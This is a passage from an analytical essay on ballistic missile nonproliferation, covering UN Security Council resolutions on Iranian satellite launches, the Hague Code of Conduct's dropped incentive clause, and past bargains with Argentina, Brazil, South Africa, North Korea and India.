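These are net present values, which treat money earned or spent in later years as worth less than money today. The real results would probably have been worse. Early American small launchers needed 57 flights on average before three-quarters of their launches had succeeded, and four of India's first seven launches had failed. Chow expected India and Israel to do no better than Brazil, and South Africa, Argentina, Indonesia and others to do worse because they had invested less and would have to spend more.

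Chow concluded that suppliers could refuse to help without feeling that they were depriving a poor country of income. His figures also point to a risk in refusing. Without foreign technology, Brazil would lose $600 million more on its launchers, and the only profitable programmes in the table include missile sales. He acknowledged that heavier losses would give a country more reason to export missiles to recover its costs. He relied on pressure from MTCR members to prevent that, and Brazil's government gave up military ballistic missiles two years later.

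He was broadly right about the money. Brazil's VLS launcher failed in flight in 1997 and 1999, and in August 2003 a third caught fire on the pad, killing 21 people. Brazil has still not reached orbit with its own rocket. India has been far more successful, yet the German research institute SWP puts its share of the global space market, which covers much more than launches, at only around 2 per cent. Competition has also become tougher. According to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, the United States leads in launches by nearly every measure, and SpaceX offers regular and relatively affordable flights.

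But states also want launchers for reasons other than profit. Sheldon reports that Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are now seeking their own, despite the cheap launches on offer, partly out of rivalry and partly to be sure of reaching space without anyone's permission. Chow thought the worry about permission was exaggerated, because many countries with different politics sold launches and would all refuse a customer only if it behaved as badly as Saddam Hussein. He wanted the United States and the other main providers to promise to launch any country's satellites on time and at a reasonable price, which would have offered access to space without sharing launcher technology.

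In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to launch 36 satellites for the London-based company OneWeb unless the British government sold its stake in the firm. OneWeb lost the launch, and Russia kept the satellites. Within weeks the company had booked other rockets, as Chow would have predicted. Some were American, and the rest were Indian rockets whose hydrogen-fuelled upper stage India had developed itself.

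## Iran's satellite launches and the Security Council's wording

The Code does not forbid satellite launches, but the UN Security Council has ordered North Korea and Iran not to launch anything using ballistic missile technology. The Council's decisions bind every UN member and override other treaties, including the Outer Space Treaty, so neither country can cite a right to use space peacefully as grounds for ignoring them. The Council gave Iran this order in 2010 and replaced it with a request as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. Since September 2025, governments have disagreed about whether the order is back in force.

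### From "ballistic missile" to "ballistic missile technology"

The Council first used this wording against North Korea. In 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, it demanded that the country launch no more ballistic missiles. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket that it described as a satellite launcher. The country had joined the Outer Space Treaty a month earlier and had told the UN's shipping and aviation agencies where the stages would fall. The Council condemned the launch anyway. After a second nuclear test that May, the Council widened its demand to "any launch using ballistic missile technology" (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). This wording covers practically any rocket that can reach orbit, whatever it carries.

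A year later the Council used similar words in resolution 1929 on Iran, which was enriching uranium in defiance of earlier resolutions. All five permanent members voted in favour, including Russia and China. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) records that Brazil and Turkey voted against it and Lebanon abstained. Brazil objected because it had just helped to negotiate a nuclear fuel swap with Iran and thought that sanctions would wreck it, not because of anything to do with rockets.

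The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Its passage on missiles is paragraph 3 of an annex.

| | North Korea, resolution 1874 (2009) | Iran, resolution 1929 (2010) | Iran, resolution 2231 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | "Demands" and "decides" | "Decides that Iran shall not" | "Iran is called upon not to" |
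| Missiles concerned | All ballistic missiles | Those "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | Those "designed to be capable" of it |
| Launches | "any launch using ballistic missile technology" | "launches using ballistic missile technology" | "launches using such ballistic missile technology" |
| End date | None | None | October 2023 at the latest |

Even FDD (2017), a Washington think tank very critical of Iran, accepts that in UN language "calling" on a state is weaker than deciding what it must do. The resolution's wording supports this reading, since states "shall comply" with most of the annex but are only called on to comply with paragraph 3.

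The word "such" also narrowed the 2015 version. The 2010 order covered any satellite launch whose rocket used ballistic missile technology of any kind. The 2015 request covered a launch only if the technology came from missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons, so governments argued for eight years about what "designed" meant.

### Iran's four launchers

Iran put its first satellite into orbit on its own rocket in February 2009. Four types of Iranian launcher have now reached orbit.

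| Launcher | Run by | Design | Years of successful orbital launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safir | Civilian space agency | Liquid fuel; first stage from the Shahab-3 missile | 2009, 2011, 2012, 2015 |
| Simorgh | Civilian space agency | Liquid fuel; larger, with a cluster of engines | 2024 (twice) |
| Qased | Revolutionary Guards | Shahab-3 first stage, solid-fuel second stage | 2020, 2022, 2023 |
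| Ghaem-100 | Revolutionary Guards | Three solid-fuel stages | 2024 (twice) |

The 2010 order did not stop the programme. Three of the Safir's successes came while it was in force, including one in its last months in 2015. The Simorgh failed repeatedly before it carried three satellites into orbit at once in January 2024 (The Independent, *Iran successfully launches three satellites at once*).

The Revolutionary Guards, the military force that controls Iran's long-range missiles, run their own space programme. It became public in April 2020, when they used a Qased rocket to launch what Iran called its first military satellite.

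### The argument over the Safir and the Simorgh

Western governments chose their words carefully at first. In March 2016 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained about Iranian missile tests but did not call them illegal, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*. The same four governments called a July 2017 Simorgh launch "inconsistent" with the resolution in the UK government's *Statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and United States*. In their letter to the Council, they argued that the Simorgh could carry a nuclear warhead "if configured as a ballistic missile", according to Fox News' *US and allies call Iran's recent rocket launch threatening*. Their argument concerned a rocket Iran might build from the Simorgh, while the resolution concerned the design of existing missiles.

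France, Germany and the United Kingdom later tried to close this gap with a definition. Their *Letter dated 21 November 2019* (2019) applied the MTCR's Category I threshold, a 500 kg payload carried 300 km. They took these figures as the minimum weight of a nuclear warhead and the minimum distance at which the country firing it would be safe. Under this definition, a rocket that met the threshold was "designed to be capable" of carrying a nuclear weapon because of its technical features, "regardless of claimed intent".

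This definition is clear and easy to apply, but it makes the word "designed" almost redundant, because any rocket capable of delivering a nuclear weapon would count as designed to do so. Iran made this point in its *Letter dated 13 September 2021* (2021). By its account, the negotiators began with the 2010 wording, "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", and added "designed to be" after long talks to exclude missiles built for conventional warheads. Iran clearly benefits from this account, but the two resolutions do differ as it describes, and negotiators seldom add words to a Council resolution without a reason.

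Paragraph 4 of the annex also counts against the European definition. It controlled the trade in missile goods with Iran by referring to a UN document that reproduced the MTCR's list. The drafters therefore knew how to draw on the MTCR but did not do so in paragraph 3. Because paragraph 4 relied on the MTCR's list indirectly, Russia was correct only in a narrow sense when it told the Council that the resolution did not mention the MTCR's technical guidelines.

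Iran's *Letter dated 8 June 2020* (2020) argues that launchers are exempt altogether because paragraph 3 does not name them, their technology is not "identical" to that of nuclear-capable missiles, Iran designed them only to orbit satellites, and they cannot deliver nuclear weapons. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a missile test is already an "activity related to ballistic missiles" and the added words about launches would be pointless unless they covered some other kind of rocket. The second sets a test that the resolution does not contain, since the paragraph refers only to using missile technology. The Safir's first stage came from the Shahab-3, so it plainly used that missile's technology.

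Whether the Safir fell under paragraph 3 therefore depended on the Shahab-3. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported extensive evidence that Iran had researched in detail, in 2002 and 2003, how to arm the Shahab-3 with a nuclear warhead. The Europeans cited this finding, which is better evidence than the MTCR threshold because it concerns what Iran meant the missile to do. It is still incomplete because the research was on fitting a new warhead to an existing missile.

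Both sides also quoted a UN panel of experts that had examined the Safir in 2012. The Europeans cited the majority's view that the Safir used ballistic missile technology and derived from two nuclear-capable missiles. Russia's *Letter dated 9 June 2020* (2020) quoted a line that the Europeans had omitted from the same paragraph, in which the panel noted that the Safir itself "was not designed to carry a nuclear weapon". The panel was applying the 2010 order, under which the majority's finding was enough to condemn the launch regardless of the rocket's design. The omitted line became important under the 2015 request, which did refer to design.

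The Security Council never settled whether the resolution covered Iranian launches. Iran listed nine UN documents from 2016 to 2020 recording that Council members could not agree on the question.

### The Revolutionary Guards' rockets

The case against the Guards' launchers is stronger than the case against the Safir and depends less on definitions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom's *Letter dated 3 June 2020* (2020) describes the Qased's first flight. The Guards fired it from a mobile launcher, which armies use to hide missiles before firing and which a civilian space agency hardly needs. The launch took place at Shahrud, a site not previously linked to satellite launches, where the three governments counted four more stands suitable only for testing large solid-fuel missile motors. The second stage was a new solid-fuel motor with a movable nozzle for steering, similar to one the Guards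 had shown that February. The rocket could also control its orientation accurately above the atmosphere, which a missile must do to release several warheads at separate targets.

According to the defence publisher Janes, the European governments told the Council in 2022 that the Ghaem-100 had three solid-fuel stages and light composite materials, and that the Guards had again used a mobile launcher. A missile based on the Ghaem-100 would therefore not need the Unha's long preparation or fixed launch pad. Janes reckoned that such a missile could reach Berlin, though it would need a tougher re-entry vehicle.

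Iran had long said it limited its missiles to a range of about 2,000 km. A space programme let the Guards work on larger motors without openly abandoning that limit. The Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) calls the programme an "enabler" of missile development. That seems right, although it does not show that Iran had decided to build a longer-range missile.

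Iran replied that the site, the mobile launcher and the organisation in charge were irrelevant to paragraph 3. It said its space programme served disaster management, farming and health, and accused developed countries of trying to "demonize" peaceful technology in developing ones. That description fits the civilian launches better than the satellite that Iran itself called military. But a military satellite is not necessarily unlawful, and several Western countries have them. The Youth Group notes that governments have no agreed definition of "peaceful use" and that many take it to mean non-aggressive use.

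Iran also weakened its own distinction between ballistic missiles and space launchers by saying in the same letter that both were within its "inherent rights" and served its security.

Russia was more concerned about the precedent. It warned in its *Letter dated 13 July 2022* (2022) that the Western reasoning would allow governments to accuse "any spacefaring nation" of developing the means to deliver weapons of mass destruction. It had already objected to the Europeans' suggestion that the MTCR threshold also helped to interpret resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons and their means of delivery away from private groups. Russia argued that this reading would bar private companies everywhere from building satellite launchers of any size. The Europeans had not proposed such a ban, but it follows from their definition. Resolution 1540 avoids the problem by covering only rockets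 "specially designed" to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

Russia's *Letter dated 29 November 2022* (2022) added that the European assessment of the Ghaem-100 rested on modelling that nobody else could check, and that it confused intermediate-range with intercontinental missiles. These are fair criticisms of the range estimate, but they do not explain why a satellite launcher would need to move around on a truck.

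### From a request to a "prohibition"

Some governments wrote as if the 2015 request were an order. Israel's *Letter Iran ballistic program* alleged that a Safir launch on 6 February was a "clear violation" of an annex that "prohibits Iran from engaging in ballistic missile activity", although the annex only made a request. The European governments kept to the word "inconsistent", which was accurate if one accepted their definition.

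Paragraph 3 expired on 18 October 2023, as the Secretary-General's report to the UN Security Council (2023) confirms. Three weeks earlier, the Guards had launched another Qased, and Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2023), published the government's latest denial that the resolution applied.

The complaints continued after the paragraph expired. When the Guards launched the Soraya satellite on a Ghaem-100 in January 2024, the three European governments condemned the launch because of its technology. Their statement, the UK government's *Iran’s Soraya satellite launch* (2024), also accused Iran of "years of disregarding UN restrictions". Iran called its work in space a legitimate right, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran dismisses European condemnation of satellite launch*. Iran had the stronger legal position, since no Council resolution then in force required it to stop such launches.

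### The return of the 2010 order

The nuclear deal let its participants restore the old resolutions through a process diplomats call "snapback", which no permanent member could veto. A participant could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old resolutions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025, by which time Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes. The three European governments therefore regard resolution 1929 and five other resolutions as back in force since 27 September. The European Union restored its own sanctions on 29 September.

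Iran, Russia and China say that the earlier Security Council resolutions did not come back into force. Russia had set out its view of the procedure in advance in its *Explanatory note on the Security Council resolution 2231 (2015) mechanism* (2025). The three countries answered the European notice with a letter dated 2 September, the *Iran-China-Russia Joint Letter to the United Nations Security Council* (2025). They argue that the Europeans skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broke the deal themselves. They also hold that resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue left the Council's agenda at the same time.

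The complaint about European conduct has some basis. In October 2023 the EU and Britain kept missile sanctions that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's breaches. But the resolution allowed any participant to give notice, and the three European governments had never left the deal. The United States had left, and for that reason most of the Council rejected its attempt to use the same procedure in 2020. The Europeans probably have the stronger legal case, though no court is likely to rule on it.

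Governments that accept the return of the earlier UN restrictions no longer need to argue about the words "designed" and "such". In their view, Iran must not make launches that use ballistic missile technology, which all four of its launchers use, and other states must prevent the transfer of technical help for such launches. Russia and China hold that Iran is as free to launch satellites as any other country. They can obstruct any UN committee or expert panel set up to apply the restrictions, so the Council is unlikely to act on a new launch.

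### Launches since September 2025

In December 2025 a Russian rocket put three Iranian satellites into orbit. The launch probably did not breach the Security Council's restored order, which concerns Iran's own launches and help with them. Iran could still put satellites into orbit on another country's rocket, as India did in the early 1990s.

It is unclear whether Iran has reached orbit on its own rocket since the order returned. News in 2026 was mostly about plans. In June, Press TV's *Iran’s space program moving ahead with launch of Pars-2 satellite* (2026) reported a minister's promise of an upcoming launch. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian Space Agency head announces ongoing development in satellites, data*, the head of the space agency expected in July that a new launch site at Chabahar, on the south-east coast, would open within months. Press TV's *Iran to launch three satellites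 from Martyr Soleimani constellation by late March* (2026) gives a target of March 2027 for the first three of 24 communications satellites. Press TV is a state broadcaster, and Iranian space officials have often missed such dates.

War may have delayed these plans more than the Council did. Israel hit the Guards' base at Shahrud in October 2024. The United States and Iran fought in 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April, and in June American forces attacked radar sites on Iran's southern coast, according to AFP's *US strikes radar installations in Iran* (2026). It is not publicly clear how badly the fighting damaged the launch sites. Even if Iran has launched nothing since September 2025, that would be poor evidence that it is obeying the Council's order, which it regards as void.

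### Whether a voluntary rule became a ban

India and Brazil feared that loose wording about launchers would later be used against countries that built them. Iran's case partly supports that fear, but the voluntary rule that became binding was the MTCR's export list, not the Code. In 2006 the Security Council copied most of that list into its bans on sales to North Korea and Iran. The Europeans later used the list's main threshold to judge rockets that Iran had built itself, although exporters had not written it for that purpose. They did not rely on the Code in their letters of 2019 and 2020.

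The Council has not extended such a ban to other countries that build launchers. In January 2013 it condemned a North Korean satellite launch, but it did not object when South Korea put a satellite into orbit eight days later. South Korea was a member of the NPT in good standing, while North Korea had tested nuclear weapons. The Council in effect judged each country by its nuclear record, much as Japan had suggested in 2002.

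The Council also does not always turn a request into an order. In 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, it called on both to stop developing ballistic missiles that could carry them. Neither country stopped, and the Council never made the request an order. With Iran, the Council issued an order first and later replaced it with a request as part of a bargain.

A developing country with a civilian launcher and a clean nuclear record therefore has little reason to expect a similar ban. Its government might still worry about how the Europeans read "designed", because the Code leaves its main terms undefined too. But staying out of the Code would not protect the country from the Council, which acted against North Korea and Iran even though neither had subscribed.

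## The dropped offer to states that give up missiles

Under the first draft of the Code, subscribing states would have considered rewarding any of them that gave up its rockets. The negotiators weakened this incentive clause in 2001 and cut it in 2002. It was the closest the text came to the bargain that India and Brazil wanted, but it was vague, and a state might have had to give up its space launchers to qualify.

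### Three versions of the clause

At their Noordwijk meeting in October 1999, MTCR members discussed missile-free zones and rewards for states that did without missiles, according to Smith. Export controls make missiles harder to get but don't address why states want them. A year later, in Helsinki, the members agreed on a draft with a separate section on "incentives". They asked for media silence while they consulted other governments, but Disarmament Diplomacy's *Preventing Missile Proliferation* (2001) reproduced the text the following May.

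The section was one sentence long. Subscribing states would consider offering incentives, voluntarily and case by case, to those that chose to "eliminate their existing ballistic missile and/or space launch vehicle programmes, as appropriate". Recipients also had to promise not to have such programmes in the future.

Fedorov (2002), in *The Global Control System and the International Code of Conduct*, quotes a later version in which the incentives had become "co-operative measures". The conditions were the same, but under two new sentences a state would have to ask for cooperation and find another state "willing and able to provide it". The cooperation it received would depend on what the other state could offer.

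The final text, reprinted in SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), has no such section. One phrase remains in the preamble, where subscribing states "may wish to consider engaging in co-operative measures among themselves". Smith found this wording "so insipid" that there seemed little point in keeping it.

| Version | What states would consider | What the recipient had to give up |
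|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, October 2000 | Providing "incentives" | Missile "and/or" launcher programmes, present and future |
| Ottawa, September 2001 | "Co-operative measures", on request | The same |
| The Hague, November 2002 | "Co-operative measures among themselves", if they wish | Nothing |

Accounts differ on when "cooperation" replaced "incentives" in the draft. Van Diepen dates the change to the Paris meeting of February 2002. Smith finds it in the draft that MTCR members approved in Ottawa five months earlier. A comparison of the drafts supports him, since the two new sentences he quotes as additions made at Ottawa both appear in Fedorov's version. Ahlström also reports that delegates in Paris criticised a section on "cooperation", so the wording had probably changed before they arrived.

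The confusion may come from a news report that Van Diepen cites, Wagner's *States Meet to Discuss Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct*, which still quoted the Helsinki wording after the Paris meeting. The organisers had not published the text under discussion, so Wagner may have relied on the older draft.

Smith thought the Ottawa wording "conclusively" detached incentives from the Code, because any cooperation would take place outside it. That is true, but the Helsinki draft had named no benefit, set aside no money and obliged nobody to do more than consider a request.

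### Giving up launchers as well as missiles

The words "and/or" and "as appropriate" left open whether a state would have to give up its missiles, its satellite launchers or both. A donor could have asked Pakistan to give up only its missiles and India to give up both. It could have asked Brazil, which had already renounced military missiles, to give up its satellite launcher. Each donor would have set its own terms, and American officials who regarded the two kinds of rocket as nearly identical would probably have wanted both given up. No other provision in the Helsinki draft or the final Code involves a state closing down a civilian launcher programme.

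The clause allowed donors to ask a state to give up civilian launch technology as well as missiles. Later descriptions often leave this out. Wagner's report and Smith's account of the Code's launch mention only missile programmes, which makes the clause resemble the nuclear bargain, in which a state renounces the weapon and gets help with the civilian technology.

The clause would also have done little for countries that had already shown restraint. Its benefits were for states that eliminated "existing" programmes, so it would have given nothing to Argentina and South Africa, which had scrapped theirs in the 1990s, or to countries that had never built a missile.

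India and Brazil therefore lost less than it might seem when the clause disappeared. They lost even the vague prospect of rewards, but the Code also no longer implied that a good subscriber might give up its launchers.

### Russia's Global Control System

In June 1999, four months before the Noordwijk meeting, Russian President Yeltsin proposed a more generous plan, a Global Control System for missiles, to the G8 group of large industrial countries. Russian officials said openly that they wanted an alternative to the missile defences the United States was planning.

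Russia presented the details to more than 40 states in Moscow in March 2000. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published an unofficial translation of the conference papers. The system would have had four parts, all under the UN: notices of launches, security guarantees, incentives and regular consultations. Countries would have announced missile and space launches at least 24 hours ahead and confirmed them within 48 hours after the launch. An international centre would have collected the notices, and in a later stage countries would have used satellites or radar to check them. In August 2026, 41 governments requested the same minimum of 24 hours' notice.

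The incentives were for states that renounced missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. These states could have kept space launchers, and Russia suggested "facilitating the development of national space programs" as a reward, modeled on Article IV of the NPT, which covers sharing civilian nuclear technology. The proposal was much closer to what India and Brazil were asking for than anything the MTCR drafted.

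Russia did not explain how the offer would work. Its examples were training, information and help in using the results of space research, none of which would provide a launch. It left the list of rewards to "collective creative activity" and cited a UN conference's call for new sources of finance, but offered no money itself.

The security guarantees were meant for states that feared attack. If someone used or threatened to use ballistic missiles against a state that had none, members would take the case to the Security Council and could send medical and technical help. This added little to what the UN Charter already provides, and a permanent member could still have vetoed any Council action. Countries with ballistic missiles could also have promised not to fire them at countries without any. Smith thought such promises might have symbolic value, but noted that the United States and its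 allies were unlikely to attack with ballistic missiles anyway. Iran had more reason to worry about American aircraft and cruise missiles, which the promise would not have covered.

The United States rejected most of the plan. *Russia Proposes Global Regime On Missile Proliferation* (Rice, 2000) summarises leaked papers from a January 2000 visit to Moscow by John Holum, a senior State Department adviser. American officials supported exchanging launch notices, but called the guarantees "unfeasible". They preferred deals with individual countries to "one-size-fits-all" rewards, and warned that governments could easily use help with their space programmes for missiles. They also wanted the MTCR to remain the only forum for such discussions.

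Fedorov, a Russian analyst, shared some of these doubts. He thought nobody could really assure the security of countries threatened by missiles. He also pointed out that outsiders would have to inspect factories, design offices and test sites to tell whether a missile was meant for weapons of mass destruction, and emerging missile states were unlikely to allow that.

Still, Russia attracted countries that later stayed outside the Code. More than 70 governments, including China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, sent representatives to a second Moscow conference in February 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Holds Second GCS Conference*. The United States was the only MTCR member that stayed away. An official familiar with the talks said that India and China seemed willing to consider a code of conduct, but only under the UN. Attending the conference did not commit governments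 to giving up missiles, and Russia never reached the stage of asking them to do so.

After the Paris meeting a year later, Russia asked for parts of its plan to go into the Code. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Reported Towards Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct* (2002) quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry's request for "more detailed wordings" on technological cooperation and on guarantees for countries that gave up missiles. France's next draft dropped the section on cooperation.

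### Satellite launches at a discount

The most practical proposal was to offer launches instead of launcher technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Control System* (2001) suggests that MTCR countries could launch satellites at reduced prices for states that abandoned their missile programmes, perhaps through a jointly run consortium. Smith says Lawrence Scheinman, a nuclear non-proliferation specialist, had long advocated such consortia. Smith's own versions would also require the customer states to give up space launchers.

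A launch service would avoid the main technical objection to helping with space programmes, because the customer would hand over a satellite without learning how to build a rocket. The supplier could also stop the service if the customer went back to building missiles, but it could not take back rocket knowledge it had already shared.

The offer might not have cost much. Smith argued in 2002 that the launch market was becoming saturated while demand was shrinking, so companies had reason to share the business. If Chow was right that small national launchers lose money, many customers would have been better off buying launches, even at full price, than building their own launchers.

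But a discount would not have helped a country like India that wanted to build its own rockets. It would also have been worth little to a government that saw its missiles as protection against a neighbour, because saving perhaps tens of millions of dollars on an occasional satellite would not make up for losing a deterrent.

Smith mentions another idea, from Timothy McCarthy, that would have gone further. Suppliers could have offered more of the restricted technology to countries that accepted stricter verification. This would have addressed the Indian and Brazilian complaint directly. It would also have faced Chow's objection that inspectors can track parts but not what engineers have learned.

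Britain is a precedent, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, because it gave up its missile programmes in the early 1960s and concentrated on satellites. The example is less encouraging than it looks, because Britain stopped building long-range missiles but bought better ones, Polaris, from its ally the United States to carry its nuclear warheads. Britain had cancelled its own Blue Streak missile in 1960 but used the rocket as the first stage of a European launcher, and it later put a satellite into orbit on another rocket of its own.

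### Why the negotiators removed the offer

Van Diepen and Ahlström give different reasons for the cut. Van Diepen says the drafters feared that governments with worrying missile programmes would use the Code to get support for those programmes. Ahlström says governments outside the MTCR found the section vague and disliked the idea of "buying out" rockets with civilian uses.

Both accounts are plausible. Ahlström's fits the timing better, since France deleted the section after delegates in Paris had severely criticised it. Van Diepen's helps to explain why nobody replaced it with something firmer. Some of those delegates had asked for a stronger commitment to cooperation in return for giving up missiles and launchers, but the countries that would have had to provide it were the ones most worried about misuse.

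The fear of misuse was that a reward of rocket technology might help a missile programme, or that a government might claim the reward and secretly keep its missiles. The clause did not define elimination, and the Code had no inspectors to check whether a state had eliminated anything, so a government could have closed one factory and moved its engineers to another.

Aidan Harris's 2002 briefing *International Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* quotes the sharpest statement of the first objection, Speier's remark that trading missiles for space rockets would be like "offering peaceful nuclear explosions" to countries that refrained from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is an argument against giving states launchers, but it supports launching satellites for them. Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at the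 lowest possible charge, while the treaty still barred them from having the explosives. A launch service would similarly offer the benefits of rockets without handing them over, though nobody ever used the Article V arrangement.

A launch service would not have solved the problem of cheating. Donors could have reduced the risk by providing launches in stages, one for each verified step, but that would have required inspections that the drafters had ruled out for the sake of speed.

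Smith reports that Iran, India and Pakistan were disappointed that the draft contained nothing more concrete. His only source is an October 2001 article in *The Korea Times*, published shortly after the Ottawa meeting, so the evidence is thin. The article also predates the deletion, so the three states were reacting to a weak offer, not to its removal. They may well have wanted better terms but still been unwilling to give up their missiles, whatever the terms.

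Smith concludes that dropping the offer made the Code less attractive to the countries that the Paris and Madrid meetings were supposed to engage. That is probably right for governments that wanted space cooperation, though few of them would have given up their own launchers to get it. Ireland still spoke at The Hague in favour of using technical cooperation to persuade such countries to join.

### What Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up

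Three countries had already given up missile programmes in the 1990s, so negotiators had some evidence of what such bargains involved. Each country dealt mainly with the United States, which used pressure as well as rewards. None was responding to a general clause like the one in the draft Code.

| Country | What it gave up | What it kept | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | The Condor II missile, from 1990 | A civilian satellite programme | MTCR membership in 1993, closer ties with Washington, NASA launches |
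| Brazil | Military ballistic missiles, by 1995 | The VLS satellite launcher | MTCR membership in 1995 |
| South Africa | Its launcher and the related long-range missile, 1993–95 | A small satellite industry | MTCR membership in 1995, better relations with suppliers |

Argentina came closest to getting the launch service that Smith and others later proposed. Between 1996 and 2011, NASA launched four Argentine satellites, most of them carrying American instruments. But Argentina's government had other reasons to end the Condor missile. President Carlos Menem took office in 1989 during hyperinflation. He wanted American support over Argentina's foreign debt and was trying to bring the armed forces under control. The missile was expensive, and its link to Iraq became a serious embarrassment when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

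After the satellite launches, Argentina began developing its own new launcher, the Tronador. The Helsinki clause required recipients to forgo future programmes, so a donor could have treated the Tronador as a breach even if it was entirely civilian.

Brazil got a better deal in one respect, because it joined the MTCR without giving up its launcher. It also gave up less than Argentina did. Its arms companies had lost their best customer when the UN imposed an embargo on Iraq in 1990, and once Brazil and Argentina had ended their nuclear rivalry, Brazil no longer had an obvious enemy to aim a missile at.

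But membership did not give Brazil free access to launcher technology. In 2000 it signed an agreement with the United States that would have opened its launch site at Alcântara, near the equator, to American rockets and satellites. The agreement would have barred Brazil from spending the income on developing rockets in the MTCR's top category, which included its own launcher. Brazil's Congress never approved it. The agreement suggests that, in a deal under the Helsinki clause, Washington might have offered space business in return for limits on the launcher.

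Only South Africa gave up both its missiles and its space launcher, as the clause allowed donors to ask. By then it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, so it no longer had a warhead for a long-range missile to carry. Its war in Angola was over, apartheid was ending, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. The launcher also had poor commercial prospects. In 1999 NASA launched a small South African satellite, SUNSAT, as a secondary payload on an American rocket. In exchange, SUNSAT carried scientific equipment for NASA, so the launch was not simply a reward for disarmament.

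Van Diepen gives much of the credit to export controls, which he says contributed directly to Argentina's and Brazil's decisions by cutting off the flow of technology. Their programmes were becoming slower and more expensive before anyone discussed the benefits of ending them. The benefits still mattered because they gave civilian governments something to show soldiers and engineers who wanted to continue. But in all three countries the military case for missiles had weakened first. In 2002, however, India, Pakistan and Iran each still had rivals that they wanted missiles to deter.

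The former Soviet allies in Europe, such as Poland and Bulgaria, also scrapped their ballistic missiles, mostly with American cooperation. They were hoping to join NATO and the European Union. Harris expected the Code to appeal to such countries, which wanted to get rid of Soviet-era weapons anyway. NATO membership gives a state a military alliance in place of its missiles, which Russia's proposed guarantees did not. The Code's sponsors could hardly have offered Iran or Pakistan such an alliance.

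Libya made a similar bargain after subscribing to the Code. In December 2003 it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions over the next few years. The deal did not protect Muammar Gaddafi from the rebels who overthrew him in 2011 with the help of NATO aircraft. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason not to disarm. This makes it harder to persuade states to disarm in return for economic rewards without credible security guarantees.

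### Three satellite launches for North Korea

North Korea is the closest case to a direct test of the launch-service idea. In September 1999, a year after firing its Taepo Dong-1 over Japan, it agreed to stop flight tests of long-range missiles while talks with Washington continued. The United States announced that it would ease some economic sanctions. It had also hoped that North Korea would stop exporting missiles, but North Korean negotiators wanted about $1 billion a year in compensation for doing so.

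In late 2000 the two governments discussed a larger deal. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, North Korea would have frozen its missile programme in exchange for three satellite launches from a foreign site. It had also hinted that it might abandon the programme and stop missile exports in return for benefits including full diplomatic recognition. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, discussed missiles with Kim Jong Il in Pyongyang that October.

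The offer to launch North Korea's satellites on foreign rockets was meant to remove its civilian reason for flying its own rockets. Without those flights, its engineers would have missed the practice with staging and clustered engines that they later got from the Unha. Three launches would also have cost far less than the cash North Korea had demanded.

The negotiators never finished the deal. They had not agreed on how to verify a freeze or what would happen to the missiles North Korea had already deployed, including the Nodongs. President Clinton decided in December not to visit Pyongyang, and his successor, George W. Bush, did not resume the talks where they had stopped. Nobody knows whether North Korea would have kept its side of the deal. Kim may have wanted recognition from Washington much more than satellites, in which case the offered launches were only a way for him to give up his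 rockets without embarrassment.

The more modest agreement on flight tests lasted longer than many people expected. In September 2002 North Korea told Japan that it would extend the moratorium indefinitely, although Smith notes that within weeks North Korea was threatening to end it in a dispute over economic aid. It did not fly another long-range rocket until July 2006. Under this limited bargain, North Korea could still develop engines on the ground and sell missiles abroad. But the bargain held back the most visible part of the programme for almost seven years, whereas the Code has never required any state to stop testing.

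A later agreement failed because the two sides disagreed about space launchers. On 29 February 2012 North Korea announced a halt to nuclear tests and long-range missile launches, and the United States announced 240,000 tonnes of food aid. About two weeks later North Korea said it would launch a satellite. American officials said they had warned its negotiators that a satellite launch would break the deal, but the published statements did not mention satellite launches. North Korea fired the rocket in April, and Washington suspended the food aid.

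That failure is a good reason to name launchers in any bargain with a state that might use them to continue missile work, but it does not justify asking a country like Brazil for the same concession. The Helsinki clause allowed donors to treat the two cases differently but did not specify how, and a government considering the offer could not know which treatment it would get.

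## Whether joining the Code changed access to space

India's experience is the best available test of the peaceful-use objection, because the country spent almost fourteen years outside the Code and then subscribed to the text it had rejected. Its space programme gained partners in those years, mainly because relations with the United States improved. If the Code's wording on launchers had made other countries less willing to cooperate, as India expected in 2002, the programme should have lost partners.

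### India's partners before 2016

In October 2008 an Indian PSLV rocket launched Chandrayaan-1, India's first Moon probe, with instruments from NASA and the European Space Agency. The next year India and the United States signed an agreement on protecting American technology at Indian launch sites, which let Indian rockets carry non-commercial satellites with American parts. In January 2011 the US Commerce Department took the last units of India's space agency, ISRO, off its Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms need a special licence to supply. In September 2015, when India was still outside both the Code and the MTCR, a PSLV launched four small satellites for Spire, an American company.

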